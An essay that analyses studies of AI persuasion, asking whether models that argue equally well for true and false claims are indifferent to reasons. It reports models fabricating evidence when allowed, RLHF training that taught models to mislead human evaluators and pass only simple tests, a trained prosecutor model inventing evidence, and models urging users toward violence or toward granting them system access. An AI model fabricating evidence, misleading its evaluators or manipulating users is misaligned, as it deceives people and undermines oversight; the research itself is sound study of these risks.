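In Jones and colleagues' Experiments 2 and 3, students without feedback often resisted false advice in the first four conversations but trusted the same adviser as much as ever in the fifth. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier, perhaps because they were paid for correct answers, which Jones and colleagues' students were not, or because they answered a longer series of questions. In either case, a test with a single conversation may miss a truth advantage that would appear once people had dealt with the same persuader for a while.

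### Two models on opposite sides

Aristotle expected truth to win when two speakers are equally skilled, but none of these experiments tested this, because each participant heard only one persuader and had to think of any objections alone. AI researchers had already been experimenting with debates, partly in the hope that people could use them to get true answers from models that knew more than they did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters defended different answers to the same question in successive rounds. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers, in case a judge favoured whichever came first.

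Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, so an increase in persuasive skill can help the truth if both sides have it. They also tested "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and has no opponent. According to Jones and colleagues, arguing for the true answer gave less of an advantage in that condition when the adviser was more persuasive. They suggest that a strong persuader can make any case sound good, while a weak one depends more on having the truth on its side.

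GPT-5's results are consistent with this, since it persuaded more people than the human advisers did and had a smaller truth advantage. But the difference in truth advantage was not statistically significant, so it supports the suggestion only weakly. The chemtrails model was also a consultant without an opponent, so we can't infer from its success how it would have done against a second copy of itself arguing that the trails were condensation.

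Later work has not settled how far the debate result extends. Jones and colleagues note that debate produced a stronger truth advantage than the conversations in their own study, and they recommend testing debate on factual questions like theirs. Even if it works there, most conversations with a chatbot include no opponent to argue the other side.

### Why truth might help

Some false positions are hard to defend consistently. One of Jones and colleagues' questions was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. A model instructed to defend day 5 had to explain how something that doubles daily could take five days to double, and it conceded in 54 per cent of those conversations. Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8 per cent of conversations where they defended a falsehood, but in only 1 of 1,467 where they defended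 the truth.

Concessions like these explain part of the truth advantage but probably not all of it. When the researchers excluded them from the pooled conversations, the overall advantage shrank a little and was no longer quite statistically significant, while its tendency to grow with confidence became stronger. Excluding them may also remove some of the effect being measured, because a model may concede precisely when a participant has seen through its argument. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but they think the newer model was probably also better at following its instructions, which would make it lie more consistently.

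True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had a conversation. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message saying that a particular answer was correct. Without feedback, false hints (32 per cent) were about as effective as true ones (25 per cent) in the first four rounds. In full conversations, true answers persuaded people 81 per cent of the time and false ones 48 per cent. Something in the conversation helped people resist false answers, and the most natural explanation is that they noticed weaknesses in the arguments. This supports the idea that people respond to reasons, at least on subjects where they have something to compare the arguments with.

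Other features of a conversation can persuade people regardless of which side is true. Costello and colleagues think that models persuade mainly by presenting many relevant claims, which people cannot check during the conversation. If so, an invented laboratory result can persuade people much as a real one does. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that models were trained on far more text than anyone could read, including little-known facts and obscure versions of conspiracy theories. This helps models correct misconceptions, but it could equally help them find an odd fact that makes a false theory seem credible. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage over human persuaders was related to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which can be used to argue for either true or false answers.

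Human persuaders may have a harder time with lies. In Experiment 4, the human advisers answered the questions themselves before learning which answer to defend. When they had to argue against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26 per cent if it was false. When they argued for their own initial answer, the rates were much closer, at 56 and 43 per cent. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they believe is false. Models don't face the same social and reputational consequences, as Jones and Bergen observe, and might therefore keep up a bad argument when a person would be embarrassed to continue.

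A model could also be more persuasive when arguing for the truth because it is arguing for the answer it would have given anyway. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would usually have given the correct answers if asked. If this explains their advantage with true claims, a model that had picked up a popular misconception from its training data, or whose developer had deliberately biased it, might be more persuasive when defending the error. We cannot tell from the experiments with models whether the truth of an answer or its match with the model's usual answer made the difference, because the two nearly always went together.

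The human advisers' results are some evidence that a claim's truth itself helps to persuade people. The advisers often started with the wrong answer and then had to argue for the right one. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time in those cases, about as often as when they had known the right answer from the start (55 per cent).

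## What equal persuasive effects are evidence of

In Costello and colleagues' first two studies, GPT-4o increased people's belief in a conspiracy theory when it argued for the theory about as much as it reduced their belief when it argued against it. To conclude from this that the model is indifferent to reasons, one has to infer first that it is equally skilled on both sides, and then that a persuader with this skill does not care whether it shows people reasons. The first inference is roughly sound if "skill" means the ability to persuade people by any available means, but the second is much weaker.

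### From equal effects to equal skill

Costello and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two effects, but this does not show that the effects were equal. A study can miss a real difference because it has too few participants or they vary too much. As Halsey explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), the usual significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

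In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between true and false answers could easily have been due to chance. When they pooled conversations from all four experiments, the models succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 71 per cent with false ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The pool also included more people who were confident of their answers, so the larger sample was not the only change. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the first result that truth never helps.

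*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends specifying the smallest difference that would matter and then testing whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. This can show that any difference is too small to matter in practice, though it cannot show that the difference is exactly zero, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out.

Costello and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than about 4 points in either direction in Study 1, and of more than about 3.6 in Study 2. Those bounds are fairly tight, but the effects themselves were only 12 to 14 points, so the true side in Study 2 could have had an undetected advantage of more than a quarter of the effect. Whether that matters depends on how large an advantage a persuader guided by reasons should have. The argument from equal persuasiveness includes no figure to test, only the claim that such a persuader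 would do "better" on the true side.

Equal averages can also come from different patterns of change. If one persuader moves everybody by 12 points, and another moves a quarter of the audience by 48 points and the rest not at all, both have an average effect of 12 points. Study 1 found a milder difference of this kind. The case against a theory produced more of the very large changes than the case for it, and the full distributions differed significantly between the two sides, though the rating scale may explain part of this.

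The equality also depends on what the audience could check. The model made about 35 claims per conversation in the first three studies, and participants had to judge them without leaving the chat. Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind from the receiver's side". Equal persuasive effects show that participants couldn't tell true positions from false ones in those conditions, but not whether the model distinguished them or was indifferent to the difference.

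Finally, the model argued differently for the two sides. In Study 1, 26.5 per cent of its checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8 per cent of its claims against them. Jones and colleagues found a similar contrast in their quiz conversations. Models made false statements in 7 per cent of conversations when defending true answers and in 94 per cent when defending false ones. They relied more on mathematics and general principles when defending true answers, and were more likely to begin by granting that the other person's view was understandable when defending false ones.

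The model was equally able to move unsure people toward the theories and away from them when it could make any claim, true or false. It could not do this equally well with accurate claims, since arguing for the theories became much less effective once the researchers told it to be truthful.

### From skill to disposition

Even a perfect measurement of the model's persuasive skill wouldn't show how it uses that skill when it has a choice, because the researchers chose which side it argued. A model that says whatever works will argue that chemtrails are real when told to. A model that would normally give people the best reasons it has may do the same if it has also been trained to follow instructions. Both models could produce the same effect sizes.

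Jones and colleagues note that people and AI systems might persuade better when they can choose their own positions. If so, the equal effects in these experiments might not hold when persuaders choose their side.

Even students who had learned to distrust Jones and colleagues' adviser could not tell from its mistakes whether it had been instructed to mislead them or was making honest errors.

### An illustrative calculation

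We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much evidence equal effects might provide. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and we start by giving each a probability of 0.5. Either the model is indifferent to reasons, or reasons guide it when it is free to choose a side but it obeys instructions to argue for a particular one.

Now we learn that the model persuades equally well on both sides under instruction. Say the probability of this result is 0.8 if the model is indifferent and 0.7 if it is guided by reasons but obedient. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the model is indifferent becomes

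(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

The result has raised the probability from 50 to 53 per cent. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and this result was almost equally likely under both.

Next, suppose we don't assign the model a side, and it talks to people who disagree about a question on which the evidence clearly favours one answer. It might agree with each user, or it might keep to the supported answer. The table gives invented probabilities for both outcomes.

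| What the model does when free | Probability if indifferent | Probability if guided by reasons | Resulting probability of indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with each user | 0.7 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Keeps to the supported side | 0.3 | 0.9 | 28% |

To get these results, it is easiest to work with odds. After the equal effects, the odds of indifference are 8 to 7. Siding with each user is seven times as likely from an indifferent model, which makes the odds 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Keeping to the supported side is only a third as likely from an indifferent model, which makes them 8 to 21, or 28 per cent. (This assumes that, for each kind of model, its success under instruction does not affect how it behaves when free.)

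The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.7. If it were 0.2, equal effects alone would raise the probability of indifference to 80 per cent. Someone convinced by the argument from equal persuasiveness would defend a low figure by saying that a model guided by reasons would rarely do equally well on both sides, even under orders. But the experiments give good reasons for a higher figure, since the audience was unsure, could not check the claims and faced a model that was allowed to invent evidence. Any obedient persuader who invented evidence would have had a fair chance of doing equally well on both sides.

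Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, came closer to giving models a free choice. They first identified the views of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, discarding questions if rewording them changed any model's answer. They then asked each model which side it would like to defend before a judge described as likely to reject the model's view. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side. Without this description, the models rarely abandoned their earlier view.

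It would be a mistake to apply the 89 per cent to these models, even though their behaviour looks like siding with each user. They knew that their task was to persuade the judge, and an ambitious debater with a choice of sides would also pick the easier one. The questions had no agreed answer, so a model that changed sides was not necessarily leaving the better-supported one. The models rarely switched when no judge was described, which suggests that they did have leanings of their own, though they readily gave these up to win.

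### An indifferent persuader can favour the truth

Even if equal effects are weak evidence of indifference to reasons, a truth advantage is not good evidence of concern for them, because a persuader who cares only about results will use true arguments wherever they work better. Gorin's politician used true arguments because her voters cared about the environment.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues show how this can happen with models. They had models write up to 16 versions of an argument about a short story, and another model picked the version it judged most persuasive. That model could not read the story, and the researchers did not tell it which answer was right. This selection gave the correct side a larger advantage when two models debated, but when one model argued to a judge unopposed, more selection helped the wrong side more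 than the correct side, and the judge's accuracy fell.

The selection favoured persuasiveness both in debates and when judges heard a single adviser. With the most persuasive models, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent of the time after hearing one adviser. They did better after debates because an opponent could point out what was wrong with a false case. Someone who saw only the debates might have concluded that the models cared about truth, although nothing in the selection required them to.

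The original proposal for training AI systems through debate relies on this possibility. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), two agents compete to convince a human judge, and the central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, then at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy, both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can because that is how to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates. The same two agents could then look honest in one debate and dishonest in another, even though their goal had not changed.

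An opponent is not always necessary. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when people with an interest in a decision will reveal what they know, provided that the decision-maker can verify it. They found that competition between the interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, including about what those parties want. For example, a man selling a used car might be able to hide its service record but not forge one. A shrewd buyer will assume the worst if he doesn't show it to her, so he benefits from showing any record that is better than she fears. A naive buyer might not think to ask. Competition does not generally solve the problem for such a buyer, although Milgrom and Roberts think it can help if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

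The chemtrails model, by contrast, could make up any evidence it lacked, so its audience could not learn much from what it left out.

An apparent advantage for true positions might come from the model's earlier views rather than from the positions being true. Carro and colleagues found that, on questions where neither side was officially correct, models won more often when defending the side that matched their earlier views. If a model's views are true on most factual questions, the same tendency will look like an advantage for truth. The result is not conclusive, because the judge was another language model that tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, and it may have shared the debaters' leanings. Also, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, it rated those that went against the models' own views as clearer and more relevant.

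### If reasons had done the persuading

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still say that something other than reasons must have persuaded people in the conspiracy studies. Participants heard either a well-supported case or a badly supported one. If reasons had persuaded them, the well-supported case should have moved people further, but on average it did not.

This is partly right, but equal effects can have different causes. The truth constraint weakened the case for the theories but hardly affected the case against them, so genuine reasons may account for most of the persuasion against the theories and much less of the persuasion for them.

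Equal effects also don't show that the audience was indifferent to reasons. Laboratory findings of barium in the air would be some reason to suspect that somebody was spraying it. A person who hears about such findings and cannot check them is not foolish to become more suspicious, because she is responding to what would be evidence if it existed. The equal effects show that she could not tell invented evidence from real evidence in that conversation.

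The defender can argue that a model guided by reasons would not have invented the barium findings, even with permission. It would have argued for chemtrails using the few genuine considerations available, and would probably have persuaded less well than when it argued against them. On this view, GPT-4o's equal success on both sides suggests that it was not guided by reasons.

I think this is the best version of the argument, but it uses the equal effects only as a clue that the model fabricated evidence. We can check what the model wrote for fabrication directly. Once we know how much it invented, its success at persuading people adds little evidence of indifference, since a model that invented just as much and persuaded nobody would have made the same choices.

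### Readiness to fabricate on request

The prompts in Studies 1, 2 and 4 assigned the models a side to argue and allowed, but did not require, them to make things up. Most of the models did so when arguing for the theories, some of them heavily, while GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for the theory at all. An instruction hides a disposition only if every model would respond to it in the same way. These models responded very differently, so what each one did is evidence about that model.

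Suppose a client asks two lawyers to forge a laboratory report. One refuses and the other agrees. Although the forgery was the client's idea, the second lawyer's agreement shows that she is willing to fabricate evidence, which the rules of her profession forbid no matter who asks.

Fabrication matters under Klenk's definition because an invented finding cannot reveal a reason. So unless a persuader believes the finding is real, the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why the persuader includes it. GPT-4o probably did not make most of its false claims by mistake, since it avoided most of them when the researchers told it to be accurate.

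However, this is a disposition to fabricate when the prompt allows it, which is narrower than a general indifference to reasons. An employee who lies to customers because his manager says it is fine, and stops when she tells him to, has a serious fault, but he may still be honest in jobs where nobody suggests lying. The fault matters more in a chatbot, because users normally can't see whether its system prompt permits lying.

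GPT-4o invented far fewer claims when arguing against the theories, although it had the same permission, and this difference is also hard to interpret. It may have preferred accurate claims and invented others only when it ran short of them. A persuader who chose every claim for its effect might show the same pattern if accurate claims worked well enough. The model may also have been imitating the writing it had seen on each side, since texts that promote conspiracy theories contain many false claims.

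People also fabricate on request. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers assigned to defend a wrong answer made false statements in 88 per cent of conversations, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-5. Some of those people were probably mistaken, since advisers defending the right answer still made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. One of them claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in under 5 per cent of conversations when defending the right answer, mostly by getting a detail wrong, so its false statements for wrong answers were more clearly a result of the assignment.

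But a wrong answer in physics is difficult to defend without saying anything false. The 96 per cent therefore reflects both a willingness to argue the assigned side and a willingness to invent support for it. Only inventing support resembles what the lawyer with the forged report did.

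## Whether the skill reveals what a model was trained to do

Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 which answer to defend, but it must have learned in training how to make a wrong answer sound right. This suggests a weaker version of the argument from equal persuasiveness. Equal skill may not show that a model is indifferent to reasons, but perhaps it shows that the developers rewarded the model for persuading people, whatever the evidence. A model that is good at a task was probably trained on how well it did that task.

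### A reward that depends only on the audience

In reinforcement learning, of which approval training is one form, developers give each of a model's messages a number called a reward and make highly rewarded kinds of message more likely. Let m be a message, e the evidence on the question, and a the audience's response, such as a rating or a change in belief. A training objective is reason-indifferent if the reward R depends on the audience's response alone, so that for some function g

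R(m, e, a) = g(a).

If e and e′ are two bodies of evidence that support opposite sides, it follows that

R(m, e, a) = R(m, e′, a).

In words, changing which side the evidence supports leaves the reward unchanged as long as the audience responds in the same way.

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a damp patch on her wall. The patch appears only in winter, and the plans show no pipe behind it. The chatbot gives one answer that attributes the patch to condensation, citing both facts, and another that attributes it to a leaking pipe, on the ground that damp nearly always comes from pipes. She finds both answers helpful and gives each four stars. If the reward is the number of stars, the sound answer and the unsound one get the same reward. Now suppose that the patch stays wet all summer and the plans show a pipe behind it. The evidence now favours a leak, but if she still gives each answer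 four stars, the rewards don't change.

A homeowner who had studied the plans, however, would probably give fewer stars to the answer that contradicted them. A reason-indifferent objective can therefore still favour good reasons in practice, although how much raters' own sensitivity to reasons affects the reward is an open question.

*TruthRL* (2025) describes an objective that is not reason-indifferent. It scores a model by

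w₁ × Acc + w₂ × Unc − w₃ × Hall,

where Acc stands for correct answers, Unc for admissions of uncertainty, Hall for hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), and each w for a weight. If the evidence points to the true cause of the damp, this score favours condensation in the first case and the pipe in the second, however many stars the homeowner gives. But it does not reward good reasons as such. An answer that blamed condensation because of the phase of the moon would be just as correct as one that cited the plans.

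### Where skill on both sides can come from

A model could learn to argue both sides just by predicting what people have written for each, without being trained on an objective that is indifferent to reasons. At that stage of training, the score doesn't depend on how anyone responds.

If this is the main source of the skill, the model should argue best on topics people have written about most, and less well on topics they have written little about, such as a parking dispute in a small village. It should tend to repeat the mistakes that writers on each side make, as GPT-4o may have done with conspiracy theories. The skill should also appear in models that nobody has trained to persuade.

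Persuasive skill does appear in models that were not trained to persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Two open models from Meta, which the researchers had trained only for general conversation, moved people by an average of 7.3 points. Among models with the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them to predict text added about 1.8 points.

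The skill may also come from training to follow instructions. A developer who rewards a model for doing what users ask will reward it for writing speeches for and against the same motion. If this is the source, changing the instruction should change the side the model argues and often its methods as well. GPT-4o's methods changed in this way under Costello and colleagues' truth constraint. A model trained this way should also stop arguing for a side when it is no longer asked to, unless something else in its training makes it continue.

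The developers may instead have trained the model to persuade, in which case the weaker argument would be right about that model. This training should make the model more persuasive and lead it to make more use of whatever moved the people it trained on, so its methods should depend on who those people were. The habits might also spread to other kinds of conversation, including some where the user only wanted information. Approval training could have a similar but milder effect, because one way to please a rater is to convince her that the answer is right.

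A commercial chatbot has usually had the first two kinds of training and some approval training. Each kind could produce equal skill on both sides by itself, so a test that finds this skill can't separate their contributions. Researchers have met a general version of this problem when trying to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several rewards may fit the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what the agent did might not reveal which one is correct.

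### When a model learns something other than its objective

Knowing the reward would not tell us the model's disposition either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which an agent, a program that plays a video game, was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it headed for the end and often left the coin behind. Although the reward had always been for the coin, the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which had earned just as much during training.

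The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carries over to the new situation while the goal its developers intended does not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition from reinforcement learning to any kind of machine learning, so it can apply to language models.

Training that rewards a model for giving good reasons could still make it indifferent to them. If developers reward only well-supported answers, but nearly all their examples of good support contain statistics, the model may just learn to include statistics. It would receive full reward throughout training, but it may invent statistics when asked about something for which none exist.

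The opposite can also happen. Suppose developers reward a model purely for changing the minds of engineers who check every figure. Only good evidence persuades these engineers, so the model may learn to find the best evidence and present it clearly. It might keep doing this with people who never check anything, much as the agent kept running to the end of the level. The objective would be reason-indifferent, but the disposition would be close to what Klenk wants from a persuader. I know of no experiment that has produced such a model, and further training on gullible people would plausibly undo the habit.

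### Selecting replies for their effect

Since a finished model's skill reveals neither its objective nor its disposition, researchers have varied the training and looked at what changes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much a reply will change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

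Selecting replies worked better at persuading people than imitation did. It added 2.32 points to the 7.3 that Meta's two models had achieved without it, an increase of nearly a third, but the share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating conversations that the researchers had picked for their persuasiveness added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. The models may have picked up GPT-4o's greater accuracy along with its style, since many of the conversations came from it.

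Commercial models gained less from the selection, improving by an average of about 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so picking the one the reward model scores highest makes less difference.

The selection method closely resembles Klenk's example of the software that keeps the winning web page. The reward model scored replies by their predicted effect, and nothing in the procedure checked whether they gave the reader a reason. On Klenk's view, the combined system's choice of means would have the function of changing minds. But the researchers only chose among the persuading model's replies and did not change the model, so it would have written the same way with the reward model switched off.

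The small loss of accuracy also seems to have been a by-product. Selection increased the number of factual claims in a conversation by 1.15 on average, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. When the researchers told one of Meta's models to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made conversations more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. So selection probably favoured replies that were full of information even when they contained errors, which is similar to how Frankfurt's bullshitter tolerates falsehood.

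The experiment is weaker evidence about arguing for true and false claims, because it used political opinions, such as views on taxation or immigration, and many of these had no correct answer. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues describe balancing liberal and conservative positions when generating much of the list. This stopped the results from depending on one political side, but it could not reveal whether true claims have an advantage.

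### Training on approval

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), did have correct answers. In it, Wen, Zhong and colleagues distinguished three things people often confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what reward it earns in training. (RLHF is the technical term for approval training.) If the reward only approximates human approval, and approval only approximates correctness, training can raise reward and approval without improving correctness.

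The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards for it, one learned from judgements of such arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

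After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became more likely to accept mistakes:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
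| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model already fabricated evidence before the training, but it might, for example, start out defending answer A and finish by defending answer B, which gave the mistake away. After the training, its fabrications were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correctness itself. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. But on the story questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. One would expect this from a reward that depends on the answer and not on the reasons for it.

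Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously qualify these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the stories. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, and they estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that it learned to sound convincing instead.

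When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They tested only the reward based on general preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the answers, but the older model or something else in the original set-up must also have contributed to the gap.

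Chandna and colleagues argue that the study provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary approval training encourages models to mislead, though they do not deny that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so. They seem right, but the flaw they found also makes the story task an unusually clear example of an objective that is indifferent to reasons. A reward model that has never seen the story must give an argument the same score whichever answer the story supports. The original experiment provides some evidence of what a small model may learn from such an objective, but less evidence about commercial chatbots, whose raters can often check at least part of an answer.

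### Training a prosecutor

The largest changes in methods come from a study in which the reward was persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues built a game from records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror, replied to the prosecutor over three rounds, and reported after each round how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was

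μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of convicting at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and r_f is a score for writing in the right format. Apart from this last term, the reward depended only on how far the juror had moved.

The list of evidence was fixed, so the researchers could identify claims that went beyond it, which is much harder in an open conversation about politics. They trained the prosecutor on 1,121 cases and tested it on another 100. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10 per cent, one prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 to 86 points over the training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Another automatic judge counted how many kinds of objectionable strategy appeared in each game, including misrepresentation and pressing the juror to change its belief. That count rose by more than a quarter.

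The training audience also made a difference. A prosecutor trained on a neutral juror used false information in 73 per cent of its games, while one trained on the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. Fabrication also increased in two games not used in training, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and the other about giving nutritional advice.

The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. They found that logical argument, false information and pressure were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Wei and colleagues write that the objective "does not distinguish between them", which makes it reason-indifferent. The prosecutor could have improved by arguing more logically, and perhaps it did to some extent, but the reward did not favour that over making things up.

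It is less clear that the prosecutor became indifferent to reasons. Wei and colleagues asked it whether claims it had fabricated were true according to the evidence. Later versions of the prosecutor invented more obvious falsehoods, but were worse at recognising the same falsehoods when asked. All versions did worse when asked mid-trial than when asked the question on its own. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like confusion about what the record contained. A persuader who mistakes an invention for evidence may still be trying to show people their reasons, although here the training had apparently caused the confusion.

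No humans took part in the game. The same model played the juror and judged the prosecutor's strategies, so the prosecutor may have learned to exploit that model's quirks. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, so the experiment did not test whether it would have been as good at defending the accused.

### What a before-and-after comparison adds

Two versions of a model that differ only in their last stage of training have learned from the same text and had the same earlier training in following instructions. If researchers give both versions the same prompts and audiences, those shared sources cannot explain a difference between them. The Old Bailey prosecutor fabricates six claims after the last stage of training and one before it, so that stage caused the increase. If researchers had tested only the finished prosecutor, they would have found a persuasive model that invents evidence,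 but they could not have told whether it learned to do so in that stage or from earlier text such as crime fiction.

Researchers can also compare the Bullshit Index before and after approval training. But in all these comparisons, more practice at the task might change a model whatever the reward. To help address this, researchers can train another copy of the starting model on a different reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded correctness. Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting points for objectionable strategies. They got the best balance between persuasion and acceptable methods when they combined this penalty with guidance on strategy and a few examples of clean argument. If two copies persuade about equally well but one fabricates far less, their rewards have changed their methods, which measuring persuasion alone would not reveal.

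Comparing a model before and after training shows only what the training changed. Wen and colleagues' story model already fabricated evidence before approval training, so it would have been an unreliable source on the stories even if the training had changed nothing. Finding out what a model does with its skill requires examining its behaviour directly.

People outside AI companies can rarely make a clean comparison between versions of a commercial model. Hackenburg and colleagues came close by testing the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the gain in persuasion to changes in post-training. They cannot say whether OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing people, for providing more information or for something else, because the company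 does not disclose enough about its methods.

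## Tests that separate indifference from skill

People who cannot compare two stages of a model's training can still study how the finished model behaves. Several research groups have tried to measure both how models tend to influence people and how far they can change people's minds. But most of these groups told the model which side to argue for or what goal to pursue, so their results show more about obedience than about concern for reasons.

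### Attempts instead of successes

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) designed the Attempt to Persuade Eval to count attempts to persuade, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Their paper, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, explains why. Measuring success on the worst topics would require exposing real people to things like terrorist recruitment, and simulated users are a poor guide to what people would believe. An attempt that fails in a test might also work on someone more vulnerable.

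The topics range from plain facts and harmless opinions (cake is better than pie) through political controversies and conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. One category covers attempts to get around safety controls, such as persuading the user to give the model full access to a computer system. Every model argued for the harmless topics when asked, but the models differed on the rest. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus was among the more cautious models, but it still tried to persuade in around 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of the plainly harmful topics, and almost none after the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards.

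Counting attempts distinguishes a model that won't argue for a position from one that argues for it badly. The average effect on belief can't distinguish them, as GPT-5.2's results in the conspiracy studies showed. But the count doesn't show why a model refuses. After Kowal and colleagues reported their findings to Google, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 became at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme topics. Google had probably trained it to refuse more such requests, which need not have changed how it chooses its arguments when it does argue.

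### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues studied how a model argued once it had a goal. They used a language model to search every reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had told the persuading model to use specific cues, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

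The 8.8 per cent is better evidence of a disposition, because nobody had asked for those methods, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who warns that a policy will close the local hospital may be both appealing to fear and giving a good reason. The eight cues also don't cover selective or invented evidence, so a model that chose every fact purely for its effect could score zero.

If the cues made the model more persuasive, conversations with more cues should have had larger effects. On policy, the two sets of instructions produced no significant difference in belief or behaviour. On finance, the instruction to manipulate strengthened existing preferences in more people, but did not clearly reverse preferences in more people or get more of them to invest their bonus. On health, the instruction to manipulate did reverse more preferences.

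The individual cues had no consistent relation to success. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or made them distrust their environment. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the failure would lead to the appeal. Still, how much a model persuades people is a poor guide to how often it uses these cues.

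### Whether a model has a general tendency to manipulate

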